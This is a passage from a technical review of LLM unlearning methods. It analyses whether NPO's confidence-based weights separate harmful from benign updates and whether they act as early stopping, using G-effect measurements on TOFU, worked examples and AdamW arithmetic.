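| Weighted gradient ascent | $p^{\alpha}$ | $p_0^{\alpha}$ | falls to 0 like $p^{\alpha}$ | $\alpha$: 2 to 7 |
| Loss $p^{\beta}\log p$, fully differentiated | $p^{\beta}(1+\beta\log p)$ | $p_0^{\beta}(1+\beta\log p_0)$ | crosses 0 at $p = e^{-1/\beta}$, then negative | $\beta$: sets the target probability |
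| Token-wise NPO | $2p^{\beta}/(p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta})$ | 1 | falls to 0 like $2(p/p_0)^{\beta}$ | $\beta$: 4 to 5 |
| Weighted token-wise NPO | $2p^{\alpha+\beta}/(p^{\beta}+p_0^{\beta})$ | $p_0^{\alpha}$ | falls to 0 like $2p^{\alpha}(p/p_0)^{\beta}$ | $\alpha$: 1.5; $\beta$: 5 to 7 |
| Saturation weight | $p/(p+\tau)$ | $p_0/(p_0+\tau)$ | falls to 0 like $p/\tau$ | $\tau$: 1 |
| Unlikelihood | $p/(1-p)$ | $p_0/(1-p_0)$ | falls to 0 like $p$ | none |
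| SimNPO, $\gamma = 0$ | $\frac{1}{n}\cdot 2\bar p^{\,\beta}/(1+\bar p^{\,\beta})$, whole answer | just under $1/n$ if memorised | falls to 0 like $2\bar p^{\,\beta}/n$ | $\beta$: 1.5 to 5.5 on TOFU |

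## Do the weights separate harmful from benign updates?

A weight that falls as the model's confidence falls reduces the total amount of unlearning. It would be more useful if it also reduced the weight of only those updates that damage retained knowledge. Wang, Zhou and colleagues argue that NPO's weight does this to some extent. They base their argument on the gradient effect (G-effect), which uses two gradients to predict whether an unlearning step will raise or lower the loss on a given set of data.

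### From one gradient step to the G-effect

Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the unlearning loss and $\mathcal{R}(D;\theta)$ the risk on a dataset $D$, which here is the average prediction loss. An unlearning step changes the parameters by $-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}$. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion gives the change in risk:

$$\mathcal{R}(D;\theta-\eta\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}) - \mathcal{R}(D;\theta) \approx -\eta\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{R}(D;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

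The G-effect is the dot product on the right, without the factor $-\eta$:

$$e = \nabla_\theta\mathcal{R}(D;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}(\theta).$$

Because of the minus sign, a negative G-effect means the step raises the risk. Unlearning aims to raise the risk on the forget set, so the unlearning G-effect should be strongly negative. On retained data, the retaining G-effect should be zero or positive. An update is harmful if its retaining G-effect is negative, and benign otherwise.

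Wang, Zhou and colleagues first derive a version of the G-effect for a whole run that uses only the gradients at the reference model. This version holds only while the parameters stay close to their starting values, so they recompute the G-effect at every step instead. The effects accumulate over a run, so if the retaining curve returns to zero near the end, the damage has stopped growing but the model has not recovered.

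The approximation can be very accurate for a single small step. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared a dot product of the same kind with the exact change in loss after one step, for direct preference optimisation and for PPO, a reinforcement learning method. The squared correlation was close to 1 for both.

*How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives the same quantity by considering a step that lowers the retain loss. This step raises the forget loss if the gradients of the two prediction losses have a negative dot product, and lowers it if the dot product is positive. The paper also argues that this dot product determines the least retention a developer must give up for a given gain in forgetting.

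### A two-parameter example

Take a model with two parameters and two forget answers. The gradients of the answers' prediction losses are $\mathbf{a} = (2,0)$ and $\mathbf{b} = (1,2)$, and the gradient of the loss on retained data is $\mathbf{r} = (0,1)$. (The bold letter distinguishes it from the probability ratio $r$ in NPO's weight.) Gradient ascent raises the two forget losses, so its own loss has the gradients $-\mathbf{a}$ and $-\mathbf{b}$. The retaining G-effects are

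$$-\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{r} = 0, \qquad -\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{r} = -2.$$

Only unlearning $\mathbf{b}$ harms retention. The average forget loss has gradient $\mathbf{f} = (1.5,1)$, so the unlearning G-effects are $-\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{f} = -3$ and $-\mathbf{b}\cdot\mathbf{f} = -3.5$. Unlearning the first answer therefore contributes almost as much to forgetting as unlearning the second and does not harm retention, so an ideal weighting would concentrate on the first.

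NPO computes its weight from the model's confidence in each answer, without using $\mathbf{r}$. The table gives the effect of four possible pairs of weights, averaged over the two answers and in units of the learning rate.

| Weight on $\mathbf{a}$ | Weight on $\mathbf{b}$ | Rise in forget loss | Rise in retain loss | Retain rise per unit of forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3.25 | 1.0 | 0.31 |
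| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.98 | 0.3 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.53 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.73 | 0.9 | 0.52 |

Lowering both weights equally slows the damage and the forgetting by the same factor. Unequal weights can improve the trade-off or make it worse, depending on which answer the model has forgotten more. Confidence weighting helps select updates only if the low-confidence answers are the harmful ones.

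The weights separate the two updates slightly in this example, but only by coincidence. A joint step at full weight raises the loss on the first answer by 3 units and on the second, harmful answer by 3.5, so the model's confidence in the second falls a little faster and its weight drops sooner. If the retain gradient were $(1,0)$, the first answer would be more harmful, with a retaining G-effect of −2 compared with −1 for the second. The weights would change exactly as before, so they would favour the more harmful answer.

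### The curves on TOFU

Only measurement can show whether such a correlation exists in a real model. Wang, Zhou and colleagues measured G-effects for Llama-2-7B on the 5% TOFU task over five epochs, or about 60 steps. They limited the analysis to one model and one task because it requires computing so many gradients.

Under gradient ascent, the unlearning G-effect fell from about 0 to $-3.5\times10^5$. The retaining G-effect followed the same course on a similar scale. The paper judges the damage over the whole run to be at least as large as the gain in forgetting, but the gain could exceed the damage before about step 20. Both curves moved back towards zero after step 40.

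These numbers depend heavily on the length of the gradient. The gradient ascent loss is the forget-set risk with its sign reversed, so the definition gives an unlearning G-effect of exactly

$$e = -\lVert\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}\rVert^2.$$

A value of $-3.5\times10^5$ therefore means a gradient about 590 units long. The unlearning curve for gradient ascent contains no information about the gradient's direction. (This follows from the definitions and is not a point the paper makes.)

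The damage was greatest in the first eleven layers and smaller in the middle and deep ones. The G-effect of the output layer, which turns the last hidden state into logits, was also large and did not return to zero as the other layers' did. This fits the constant push that gradient ascent applies to the logits, since the output layer's gradient is the push on each logit multiplied by the hidden state. With NPO, whose weight shrinks this push, the output layer's G-effect was negligible.

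Weighted gradient ascent did much less harm to retained data than gradient ascent, relative to its effect on the forget set. Wang, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to early stopping. NPO's forgetting and retaining curves levelled off much faster than those of gradient ascent and were much smaller, so NPO did less damage but also forgot less. A larger $\beta$ made both curves smaller still. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that NPO's forgetting gain outweighed its damage at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$, but the sentence reporting this describes the retaining G-effect as larger than the forgetting one, which contradicts the conclusion and is probably a slip.

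All of the forget losses caused some harm. The retaining G-effect stayed negative overall until the researchers added a retain term, and they warn that even small negative values add up over many steps.

Results for a different kind of method suggest that G-effects track real changes in what the model knows. Wang, Zhou and colleagues also computed G-effects for fine-tuning on replacement answers and found that only the early steps erased knowledge, while later ones could even help the model relearn it. In their separate benchmark runs on the same task, extraction strength on the forget set was 0.84 after this method, compared with 0.77 before unlearning.

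Still, the curves can't show whether NPO's weight selects benign updates. A method that moves slowly stays close to the original model, where even gradient ascent can cause more forgetting than damage. NPO could therefore have a better ratio of forgetting to damage than gradient ascent without distinguishing one answer from another.

### The effect of each answer

To look inside the average, Wang, Zhou and colleagues split NPO's G-effect into contributions from single forget-set answers. The PG-effect (for "point-wise") is the G-effect that gradient ascent would have on one answer alone, and NPO multiplies it by that answer's weight $W_i$:

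$$\mathrm{PG}_i = \nabla_\theta\mathcal{R}(D;\theta)\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p(y_i \mid x_i;\theta), \qquad e_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}_i\big[W_i\,\mathrm{PG}_i\big].$$

Each answer has two PG-effects, one on the forget set and one on retained data. They computed both at steps 5, 10 and 15 of NPO runs and divided the answers into five bands by weight, from 0–0.2 to 0.8–1. They left out the starting point, where every weight is 1, and all steps after 15, by which time NPO had largely converged at $\beta = 1$ and $\beta = 2$.

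NPO tended to give large weights to answers whose retaining PG-effect was close to zero, and Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that its weighting prioritises updates that do little harm. These answers also contributed little to forgetting, a side effect that they say weakens the unlearning. The distributions of the five bands differed more clearly at larger $\beta$, as expected, since the weights all approach 1 as $\beta$ goes to zero.

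However, many of the best answers to unlearn, those that did little harm and contributed a great deal to forgetting, got small weights. The band from 0.4 to 0.6 at $\beta = 1$ and the band from 0.6 to 0.8 at $\beta = 2$ tended to contain answers with strongly negative retaining PG-effects. These errors were more common at the start of the run, when they do more damage because the weights are largest. The pattern also changed noticeably between steps.

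The bands also cover a narrower range of forgetting than one might assume. Solving the weight formula for the answer's log-probability shows how much the answer has lost at each boundary:

| Boundary weight | Loss at $\beta = 1$ (nats) | Loss at $\beta = 2$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| 0.6 | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 1.39 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 2.20 | 1.10 |

These losses are for the whole answer. If a 40-token answer starts with a probability of 0.99 per token and loses 2.2 nats spread evenly across its tokens, each token is still at about 0.94, and the model can recite the answer without help. At $\beta = 1$, the top four bands therefore hold mostly answers that the model has only begun to forget, unless the loss is concentrated in a few tokens. Answers forgotten further than that are all in the lowest band, so the comparison is largely between small differences at the beginning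 of forgetting.

### Short gradients and pooled steps

A small PG-effect doesn't have to mean that an update is benign. Write $\mathbf{g}_i$ for the gradient of the answer's prediction loss and $\mathbf{r}$ again for the retain gradient. Then

$$\mathrm{PG}_i^{\text{retain}} = -\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{g}_i\rVert\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{g}_i).$$

The value is close to zero if the two gradients are nearly at right angles, in which case unlearning the answer has little effect on retained data. It is also close to zero if $\mathbf{g}_i$ is short.

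Answers with high confidence have small gradients. The gradient on a token's logit has magnitude $1-p$, where $p$ is the token's probability, and these magnitudes initially sum to 0.4 over the 40-token answer. After the answer's log-probability falls by 2.2 nats, spread evenly over the tokens, the sum is 2.5, about six times as much, while the weight has dropped from 1 to 0.2 at $\beta = 1$. If the whole fall is in two factual tokens, the sum still rises about fourfold. The sum is only a rough guide to the size of the full gradient in a deep network, but it is clear that the gradient grows and the weight falls as the model begins to forget an answer.

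If every answer's gradient pointed in the same direction and the gradients differed only in length, no weighting could improve the trade-off, because every answer would do the same amount of harm per unit of forgetting. A plot of weights against PG-effects would still show the pattern Wang, Zhou and colleagues report, with high weights where there is little harm and little contribution to forgetting. This is because the confident answers would have high weights and small PG-effects on both datasets.

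Real gradients do not all point the same way. The best evidence is the exceptional answers that have a large PG-effect on the forget set and almost none on retained data. Length can't explain this difference, since it multiplies both effects. Some forget-set answers can be unlearned with much less harm to retained data than others, and NPO often gave those answers small weights.

Pooling the three steps adds a second problem. The reference model has memorised the retain set, so the retain gradient is small at first and grows as the damage increases. For this reason alone, all PG-effects on retained data should be small at step 5, when the weights are still high. The model has changed little by then because, with the settings given for the benchmark runs, an epoch on this task lasts about 12 steps and the learning rate rises gradually over the first epoch.

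As an extreme case, suppose every answer has a weight of 0.9 and a retaining PG-effect of −1 at step 5, and a weight of 0.1 and a retaining PG-effect of −100 at step 15. The weight does not distinguish between answers at either step, but a plot that combines the two steps would show a perfect association between high weight and low harm.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also plotted the three steps separately, which removes this second problem. In these plots, they found more errors at the start and an unstable pattern. The plots still use dot products, so differences in gradient length affect them too. The researchers present all these results as distributions and give no correlation between weight and harm.

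### A fairer test

Dividing one PG-effect by the other removes the length of the answer's gradient:

$$c_i = \frac{\mathrm{PG}_i^{\text{retain}}}{\mathrm{PG}_i^{\text{forget}}} = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i}{\mathbf{f}\cdot\mathbf{g}_i},$$

where $\mathbf{f}$ is the gradient of the average forget loss. The result is the damage per unit of forgetting. In the two-parameter example it is 0 for the first answer and 0.57 for the second. If NPO's weight discriminates, answers with larger weights should have a lower $c_i$ at the same step. The ratio becomes unstable when an answer contributes almost nothing to forgetting, and in that case the cosine between $\mathbf{r}$ and $\mathbf{g}_i$ is safer.

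One could also shuffle the weights among the answers at a fixed step and recompute the G-effects. Shuffling preserves the average weight but removes any link between weight and harm. If NPO's real weights gave no better ratio of forgetting to damage than the shuffled ones, only their total would matter. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report none of these tests, so their result is compatible with weights that discriminate a little or not at all.

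Later studies have measured the length and direction of gradients separately, though for other purposes. Wang, Wang and colleagues found dot products close to zero for PPO. To learn whether the updates were weak or pointed elsewhere, they reported the gradient's length and its cosine separately for Pythia-2.8B, a small open model. The length was not negligible and the cosine was slightly below zero, so the gradients were nearly at right angles. The same check on NPO's forget-set answers, sorted by weight, would do much to show whether the weights separate harmful from benign updates.

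*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) reports the average cosine between the forget gradient and the retain gradient for several unlearning methods. The average was negative for every method, so forgetting and retention conflict in direction as well as in scale. The conflict was weakest for the paper's own method, which keeps only the gradient components whose sign agrees with the retain gradient. Each average describes an entire forget loss, so it can't show which answers a weight favours.

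*AIM* (2026) comes closer to the right design because it computes a separate gradient for each example. It measures cosines between forget and retain images in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that processes images and text, and concludes that an encoder update along the forget direction moves retained features in the opposite direction. But it takes the measurement at the first update, when every weight under NPO is 1, so a correlation between weight and harm could not be measured.

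The endpoint probing of NPO by Wang, Wang and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same dot product and sign convention as the G-effect. But it measures the loss on the final model's answers to rephrased forget-set questions, so its positive scores don't show whether the updates harm retained data.

### Saturation or key tokens

Yang and colleagues reject the view, which they attribute to the G-effect paper, that NPO's weight concentrates on key tokens. The disagreement is partly within one research group, since Qizhou Wang, the G-effect paper's first author, also coauthored theirs. When they plotted weights against token losses during training, NPO and SimNPO both gave larger weights to tokens that the model still predicted well. In their terms, both methods track saturation, SimNPO more smoothly.

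Yang and colleagues hand-labelled the tokens that carry the meaning of TOFU's answers (key tokens), with four team members reviewing each answer. They then ranked the tokens in each answer by probability throughout training. Lower-probability tokens were more often key tokens. A token-wise weight that decreases as confidence falls therefore tends to give key tokens less weight than ordinary wording.

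The claim about what NPO's weight measures is clearly right, although it already follows from the formula, which makes the weight depend on likelihood. NPO also applies one weight to a whole answer, so it can't emphasize key tokens over the words around them.

This evidence does not refute the claim about harm, because Yang and colleagues compared the weights with likelihoods, whereas Wang, Zhou and colleagues compared them with gradients on retained data. A weight that tracks saturation could still fall mostly on benign updates if the answers that the model has forgotten least were also the safest to unlearn, as in the third row of the table for the two-parameter example. But the measurements by Wang, Zhou and colleagues don't separate such a correlation from the effect of gradient length.

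Wang, Zhou and colleagues also examined the weights of individual tokens under token-wise NPO. The results give little support to the idea that informative words get larger weights. One forget-set answer states that the fictional author Edward Patrick Sullivan won "the illustrious Irwin Literary Prize". Some tokens in that phrase, such as "ill" and "Ir", had small weights, while "his" had a relatively large one. The pattern recurred in other examples and was more pronounced in the version whose weight has an extra factor of $p^\alpha$. They leave open whether the weighting is flawed or whether different tokens are informative for models than for people.

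The weight formula suggests a simpler explanation, which nobody seems to have tested on these examples. Under token-wise NPO, all tokens start at a weight of 1, so a small weight on "Ir" means that the model's probability for that token has already dropped a lot. Suppose it has fallen from 0.9 to 0.45, while the probability of "his" has fallen from 0.99 to 0.95. At $\beta = 4$, one of the values in their benchmark runs, the weights are 0.12 and 0.92. The small weight then shows that the model is already well on its way to forgetting the prize's name. The extra factor $p^\alpha$ lowers the weight of every improbable token from the first step, which would make the pattern stronger, as they observed.

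The weights also exaggerate the difference in treatment between the two tokens. The push on each token's logit is its weight multiplied by $1-p$, which is 0.065 for "Ir" and 0.046 for "his". The informative token, "Ir", still gets the stronger push, although its weight is only about one-eighth that of "his". A map of the weights alone is therefore misleading about where the unlearning acts, for the same reason that dot products are hard to interpret without the length of the gradient.

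### What the G-effect leaves out

The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues trained with AdamW and capped the gradient norm at 1. At their learning rate of $10^{-5}$, a G-effect of $-3.5\times10^5$ implies that a single plain step would raise the average forget loss by 3.5 nats. With the cap, the step would be 590 times smaller and the rise only about 0.006 nats. AdamW also rescales each parameter separately and mixes in gradients from earlier steps, so the actual update points in a different direction from a plain gradient step. Taking the dot product of the retain gradient with the optimiser's actual parameter change would avoid this mismatch.

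A first-order measure also misses damage near a minimum. The reference model was close to a minimum of the retain loss, so the gradient and every retaining G-effect were almost zero. Any move away from a minimum still raises the loss, by an amount that depends on the curvature. Wang, Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their derivation neglects curvature and that including it would require estimating second derivatives, which takes a lot of computation. This matters most in the first few steps, when NPO's weights are still large.

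They also name the choice of risk as a weakness, because a model's likelihoods can be misleading evidence of what it knows. Prediction loss on a retained answer may rise because the model now phrases the answer differently, even though it still knows the fact.

Averaging over the retained data can hide harm completely. In the two-parameter example, the retain gradient $(0,1)$ could be the average of the gradients for two retained questions, $(1,1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Unlearning the first forget answer, whose gradient is $(2,0)$, raises the loss on one of these questions by 2 and lowers it on the other by 2. The retaining G-effect is zero, so the update counts as benign even though the model has become worse at one of the questions.

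## Is a shrinking weight a form of early stopping?

NPO damages a model less than gradient ascent does, but it also changes the model less. If the smaller change fully explains the reduced damage, a developer could get the same result by stopping gradient ascent sooner. The weight's only benefit would then be that the developer doesn't have to find the right moment to stop. Several papers describe the weight in terms of early stopping, but they don't all mean the same thing.

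### Halting the run, halting an answer, or slowing it

In ordinary training, early stopping ends the whole run and leaves the parameters at their current values. In a narrower sense, it ends unlearning for each answer separately, as rules that drop forgotten examples do. In the weakest sense, the updates for each answer get smaller as the model forgets it but never reach zero.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues use the term most directly, saying that weighted gradient ascent works as early stopping because it limits the extent of unlearning. They conclude that NPO's weight does more than this because it also favours answers that do little harm when unlearned, but their PG-effect measurements support that conclusion only weakly.

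According to Wang, Wang and colleagues, the weight slows unlearning on answers whose probability has already fallen a long way, which limits excessive updates. *IMU* emphasises that NPO moves unlearning strength from some examples to others, whereas gradient ascent weights them all equally.

Two papers from 2026 argue that NPO does not stop on its own. According to *BLADE*, NPO damps the forget gradient but never brings it to zero. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* says that with either gradient ascent or NPO, the developer has to fix the number of epochs in advance, or save many checkpoints and choose one by testing them afterwards. Neither step would be necessary if the shrinking weight ended the run.

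### What the weight does to one answer

In the simplified calculation used earlier for NPO's speed, which is not from any of the papers, the shrinking weight slows the fall in an answer's probability but never stops it. If gradient ascent lowers the answer's log-probability by 1 nat per unit of time, NPO at $\beta = 1$ has lowered it by 2.9 nats after 10 units and 5.3 after 100. Between those two times, NPO's weight falls from about 0.1 to 0.01, and the answer becomes another 11 times less probable.

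Gradient ascent reaches 5.3 nats after 5.3 units of time, so a long NPO run takes this answer no further than a short gradient ascent run would. The same would be true of the whole model if every answer had the same weight at each step, because multiplying the entire gradient by a common factor changes how fast the parameters move along their path but not the path itself. With small plain gradient steps and no retain term, every NPO checkpoint would then match some earlier gradient ascent checkpoint. In this special case, a shrinking weight has the same effect as stopping gradient ascent early.

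Even then, the weight would make it much easier to stop the run at the right point. Gradient ascent goes from 5 to 6 nats in one unit of time, while NPO at $\beta = 1$ takes 128 units. A developer who misjudges the stopping time by ten units is off by 10 nats with gradient ascent and by less than a tenth of a nat with NPO.

In practice, weights differ between answers. Suppose gradient ascent lowers one answer's log-probability by 100 nats in 100 units of time and another's by 1,000. In the same time, NPO at $\beta = 1$ lowers them by 5.3 and 7.6 nats. The gap is much smaller because the faster answer loses its weight sooner. A rule that halted each answer at 5.3 nats would leave the second only 2.3 nats from where NPO does. At $\beta = 0.1$, NPO lowers the two answers by 29 and 53 nats, so the weight approximates halting much less closely.

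Experiments also show training slowing without stopping. *UPCORE* (2025), a paper on choosing which examples to unlearn, reports that NPO trained very slowly and needed many more epochs than other methods to lower the ROUGE score on the forget set, even though it trained a larger add-on matrix than gradient ascent did (rank 4 against rank 1). Token-wise NPO at $\beta = 0.1$ did not begin to hurt retained data until the last few steps of its run, so it had clearly not stopped either.

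### Comparing whole paths

If uniform slowing leaves the path unchanged, comparing paths can test for it. Zhang and colleagues have such a result from their synthetic classification problem, although they present it as a comparison of trade-offs. They trained a model with 128 adjustable parameters by plain gradient descent for 2,000 steps. At points along each run, they used KL divergence to measure how far the model's predictions were from the retrained model's, and plotted the distance on retain data against the distance on forget data. The original model started at 0.02 on retain data and 1.70 on forget data.

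NPO had a better curve than gradient ascent even when neither method had a retain term, so it does more than stop gradient ascent early. Each point on the gradient ascent curve is a possible stopping time, and early stopping alone would have put NPO's curve on top of it. The NPO curves approached the gradient ascent curve as $\beta$ went to zero. The differences in weight between examples must therefore have helped, since with plain gradient steps and no retain term, little else separates the two paths.

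This is the clearest evidence that NPO does more than end the run sooner, but it comes from a tiny model trained on artificial data, and Zhang and colleagues chose $\beta$ and each method's learning rate by grid search. The evidence is also consistent with halting example by example instead of slowing, because a rule that halts some examples before others changes the path too.

### What AdamW does to a falling weight

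The language-model experiments on TOFU use AdamW, and with this optimiser the overall size of a gradient matters less. The argument in this part rests on the standard form of the algorithm and simple arithmetic, not on measurements from the unlearning papers. For each parameter, AdamW keeps a moving average $m$ of the gradients and a moving average $v$ of their squares:

$$m_t = b_1 m_{t-1} + (1-b_1)\,g_t, \qquad v_t = b_2 v_{t-1} + (1-b_2)\,g_t^2, \qquad \Delta\theta_t = -\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}}.$$

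The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero. The formula leaves out weight decay and a small constant that prevents division by zero. The usual settings are $b_1 = 0.9$ and $b_2 = 0.999$, so $m$ covers roughly the last ten steps and $v$ roughly the last thousand.

If every gradient in a run were 100 times smaller, $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$ would both shrink by that factor and the steps would stay the same. Zhang and colleagues mention this scale invariance when they explain why changing the weight of a loss term doesn't change the effective learning rate.

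A weight that falls during the run is a different case, because $v$ still contains the large early gradients. Suppose the weight on the whole loss is 1 for the first 20 steps and 0.01 from then on, and the unweighted gradient doesn't change. At step 100, plain gradient descent's step is 1% of its original size and AdamW's is about 2.3%, so AdamW undoes part of the reduction but keeps most of it.

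The same holds for the gradual fall in the one-answer calculation. Dividing each update by the root mean square of all the weights so far, as AdamW approximately does in a short run, makes NPO at $\beta = 1$ lower the log-probability by 3.7 nats after 10 units of time and 7.2 after 100. These drops are larger than the 2.9 and 5.3 nats that NPO produces with plain gradient descent, but far smaller than the 10 and 100 from gradient ascent.

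When an answer's weight drops to exactly zero, its unlearning doesn't stop at once, because the other moving average, $m$, still contains its earlier gradients. These fade by a tenth at each step, and in a run that has been going for a while, they add up to another nine full-sized updates ($0.9 + 0.81 + \dots = 9$). On TOFU's 1% task, where a run lasts about a dozen updates, some of this effect would remain until the end.

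Gradient clipping acts before both averages and depends only on the current gradient. Wang, Zhou and colleagues used a cap of 1, which would shrink a gradient 590 units long, the extreme implied by their G-effects for gradient ascent, to a length of 1. A weight of 0.01 on every answer would reduce that gradient to 5.9 units before clipping, and clipping would still shrink it to 1. A common weight therefore has no effect while the weighted gradient is longer than the cap. NPO's G-effects were much smaller, so the cap may have applied to it less often, but Wang, Zhou and colleagues don't report gradient lengths for the benchmark runs.

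Neither clipping nor AdamW removes the differences in weight between answers. If one answer has a weight of 0.9 and another 0.01, and their gradients are about equally long, the combined gradient points almost entirely along the first answer's gradient, and rescaling it as a whole doesn't change its direction. Under clipping and AdamW, relative weights should therefore matter more than the average weight. However, AdamW rescales each parameter's update separately, so it can partly restore the influence of a low-weight answer on parameters that other answers hardly affect.

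### The retain term goes on training

An ordinary NPO run also contains a retain term, whose share of the update grows as the forget weights fall. For example, if a parameter has a forget gradient of 1 and a retain gradient of −0.1, then at a forget weight of 1 they add up to 0.9, and the step mostly serves forgetting. At a weight of 0.01 they add up to −0.09, so the parameter moves the other way and the model starts to repair the damage to its performance on retained data, which would have remained if the run had stopped.

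The same training can bring back forgotten answers that resemble retained ones. Because NPO's weight depends on an answer's current probability, the weight then rises again and the forgetting resumes. The two terms settle into a balance that keeps adjusting until the run ends. A rule that drops an answer permanently cannot resume forgetting it if it comes back.

Yang and colleagues saw signs of such repair in their runs with hard selection. In the version they examined most closely, they updated a fixed share of each answer's tokens, those with the highest probability, at full weight. With a retain term, training went through three stages. In the first, which they call unlearning, the model quickly forgot the target. In stabilisation, it recovered some of what it had lost on retained data, and in collapse it lost retained knowledge again. Sharp changes in the gradient marked the boundaries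 between stages. They advise stopping during stabilisation, when forgetting is already complete. Stopping as soon as the model had forgotten the target would have missed the recovery.

One would expect this kind of selection to produce the collapse at the end. However improbable an answer becomes, some of its tokens are always more probable than the rest, and those tokens keep a weight of 1. The forget gradient therefore never fades, and the retain term can't keep outweighing it.

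A falling learning rate can also make it look as if the shrinking weight ended a run. On TOFU, Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate during the first epoch and then reduced it linearly over the other nine. This schedule shrinks every method's steps, so it partly explains NPO's plateau in forget quality. Gradient ascent collapsed under the same schedule, so the falling learning rate alone was not enough to prevent collapse.

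### Stopping gradient ascent at its best moment

The main TOFU comparison by Zhang and colleagues evaluates every method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, which gives gradient ascent almost ideal early stopping. Choosing that epoch in a real deletion would require a retrained model. Even with this advantage, gradient ascent failed on the 5% and 10% tasks, where NPO passed.

If NPO were merely gradient ascent with a well-chosen stopping point, gradient ascent should have done about as well here. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because checking once per epoch could miss a brief peak in gradient ascent's forget quality. It has little effect on NPO's result, since NPO stays near its peak for several epochs. Averaging over five random seeds could also hide a peak for gradient ascent if it came at a different update in each run.

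*Go Beyond Your Means* (2025) reports abrupt forgetting in speech recognition, where unlearning stopped once the word error rate on the forget set reached 75%. The error rate was fairly stable for the first epochs and then jumped, often from 60% to 80% within a single epoch. The paper concludes that the exact threshold matters little. Such abruptness could still matter for the TOFU comparison, because a model that changes this fast can go from too little forgetting to too much between two checks.

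The first 20 or so steps of the G-effect curves, where gradient ascent's gain could exceed its damage, are more favourable to early stopping. Wang, Zhou and colleagues conclude from them that even unweighted gradient ascent can have a favourable balance if its extent is controlled. Zhang and colleagues used the same learning rate but larger batches, and 20 updates would be about three epochs in their runs. If the favourable period was about as long there, it would have included two or three of their checks, and forget quality was not above 0.05 at any of them. The two findings are compatible, because a favourable balance of gradients doesn't necessarily mean that the model resembles the retrained one.

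On the 1% task, every method stops early because there are few updates. After about 12 updates in the runs by Wang, Zhou and colleagues, forget quality was about 0.58 for gradient ascent and about 0.27 for NPO, both far above the threshold. Gradient ascent had lower model utility than NPO (0.54 compared with 0.62), but it had also forgotten more, with an extraction strength on the forget set of 0.057 compared with 0.122. An earlier gradient ascent checkpoint might have matched NPO on both utility and extraction strength, but the published results don't include one.

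### Selection without slowing, and slowing without selection

Yang and colleagues' experiments with hard selection and batch-level weights come close to separating the effect of relative weights from that of a falling total weight. Hard selection favours the tokens that the model still predicts well but keeps the total weight constant. Batch-level weights fall over the run but are the same for every answer in a batch.

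Both did worse than smooth token weights. Neither part seems to be enough alone, which counts against the idea that the weights just shorten the run.

Both experiments have flaws, though. Hard selection differs from smooth weights in both sharpness and total weight, and the batch weights probably fell too steeply for a fair comparison. Hard selection also compares the tokens of an answer with one another rather than with a fixed probability, so it isn't a stopping rule for tokens, although its weights of 1 and 0 resemble one.

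### The missing comparison

A direct test would compare NPO with gradient ascent that sets each answer's weight to zero once the model's confidence in it falls below a threshold. Both runs would use the same optimiser and retain term, with thresholds chosen so that the answers end at the same confidence as under NPO. If the loss on retained data were equal, NPO's gradual weighting would have no advantage over stopping at well-chosen thresholds, except that it doesn't need them. A third run could give every answer NPO's average weight at each step, to measure the effect of slowing the updates without selecting among answers. No experiment of this kind appears to have been published.

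The nearest is *BLADE*, which really does halt individual tokens. Its forget loss for a token with entropy $H$ is

$$\max(0,\ \tau\log V - H),$$

where $V$ is the size of the vocabulary and $\tau$ is the fraction of the maximum entropy at which the halt comes. If later training on retained data makes the model more certain again, the gradient returns, so the halt is reversible. A separate rule ends the run when the forget loss has almost stopped changing, judged by a moving average of the change per step relative to its peak.

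$\tau$ sets how much forgetting counts as enough. At $\tau = 0.5$, a model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens must be as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 360 of them. A retrained model is probably far less uncertain than that at most positions. In BLADE's tests with Llama-3.2-1B, the retrained models still gave forget-set answers an average probability of 0.13 to 0.17. A threshold this high would suit full removal better than matching a retrained model.

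BLADE did better than NPO on TOFU, but the comparison can't show how much halting contributed. BLADE also trains only small add-on matrices, repairs retained performance before each forgetting step, and increases the weight of the retain term whenever retained loss exceeds a limit.

*Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* halts the whole run instead. Its method, MASC, compares the original next token with its $k$ strongest rivals and computes the token's share of their combined probability. It pushes down only tokens whose share is above a limit $\rho$, and returns the first model in which no more than a fraction $\alpha$ of the forget-set tokens exceed that limit. For an answer of $T$ tokens that itself meets this condition, the paper proves that

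$$p(y \mid x;\theta) \le \rho^{\lceil(1-\alpha)T\rceil}.$$

With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.1$, the bound for a 40-token answer is about $1.5\times10^{-11}$. But the stopping rule averages over the forget set, so with these values the run could end while the model still had one answer in ten fully memorised. On TOFU's 10% task and on collections of news and books, MASC achieved a competitive trade-off in much less time than the usual methods. This suggests that ordinary unlearning spends a good deal of its time on updates that are no longer useful, but MASC also changes the forget loss, so it does not isolate the effect of stopping either.

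## Weights that use more than the model's confidence

A weight based on confidence depends only on how well the model still predicts the text. It does not indicate which tokens state the fact, how often the fact appeared in training, or how unlearning the fact affects retained data. Each method below is designed to add one of these kinds of information.

### Key tokens

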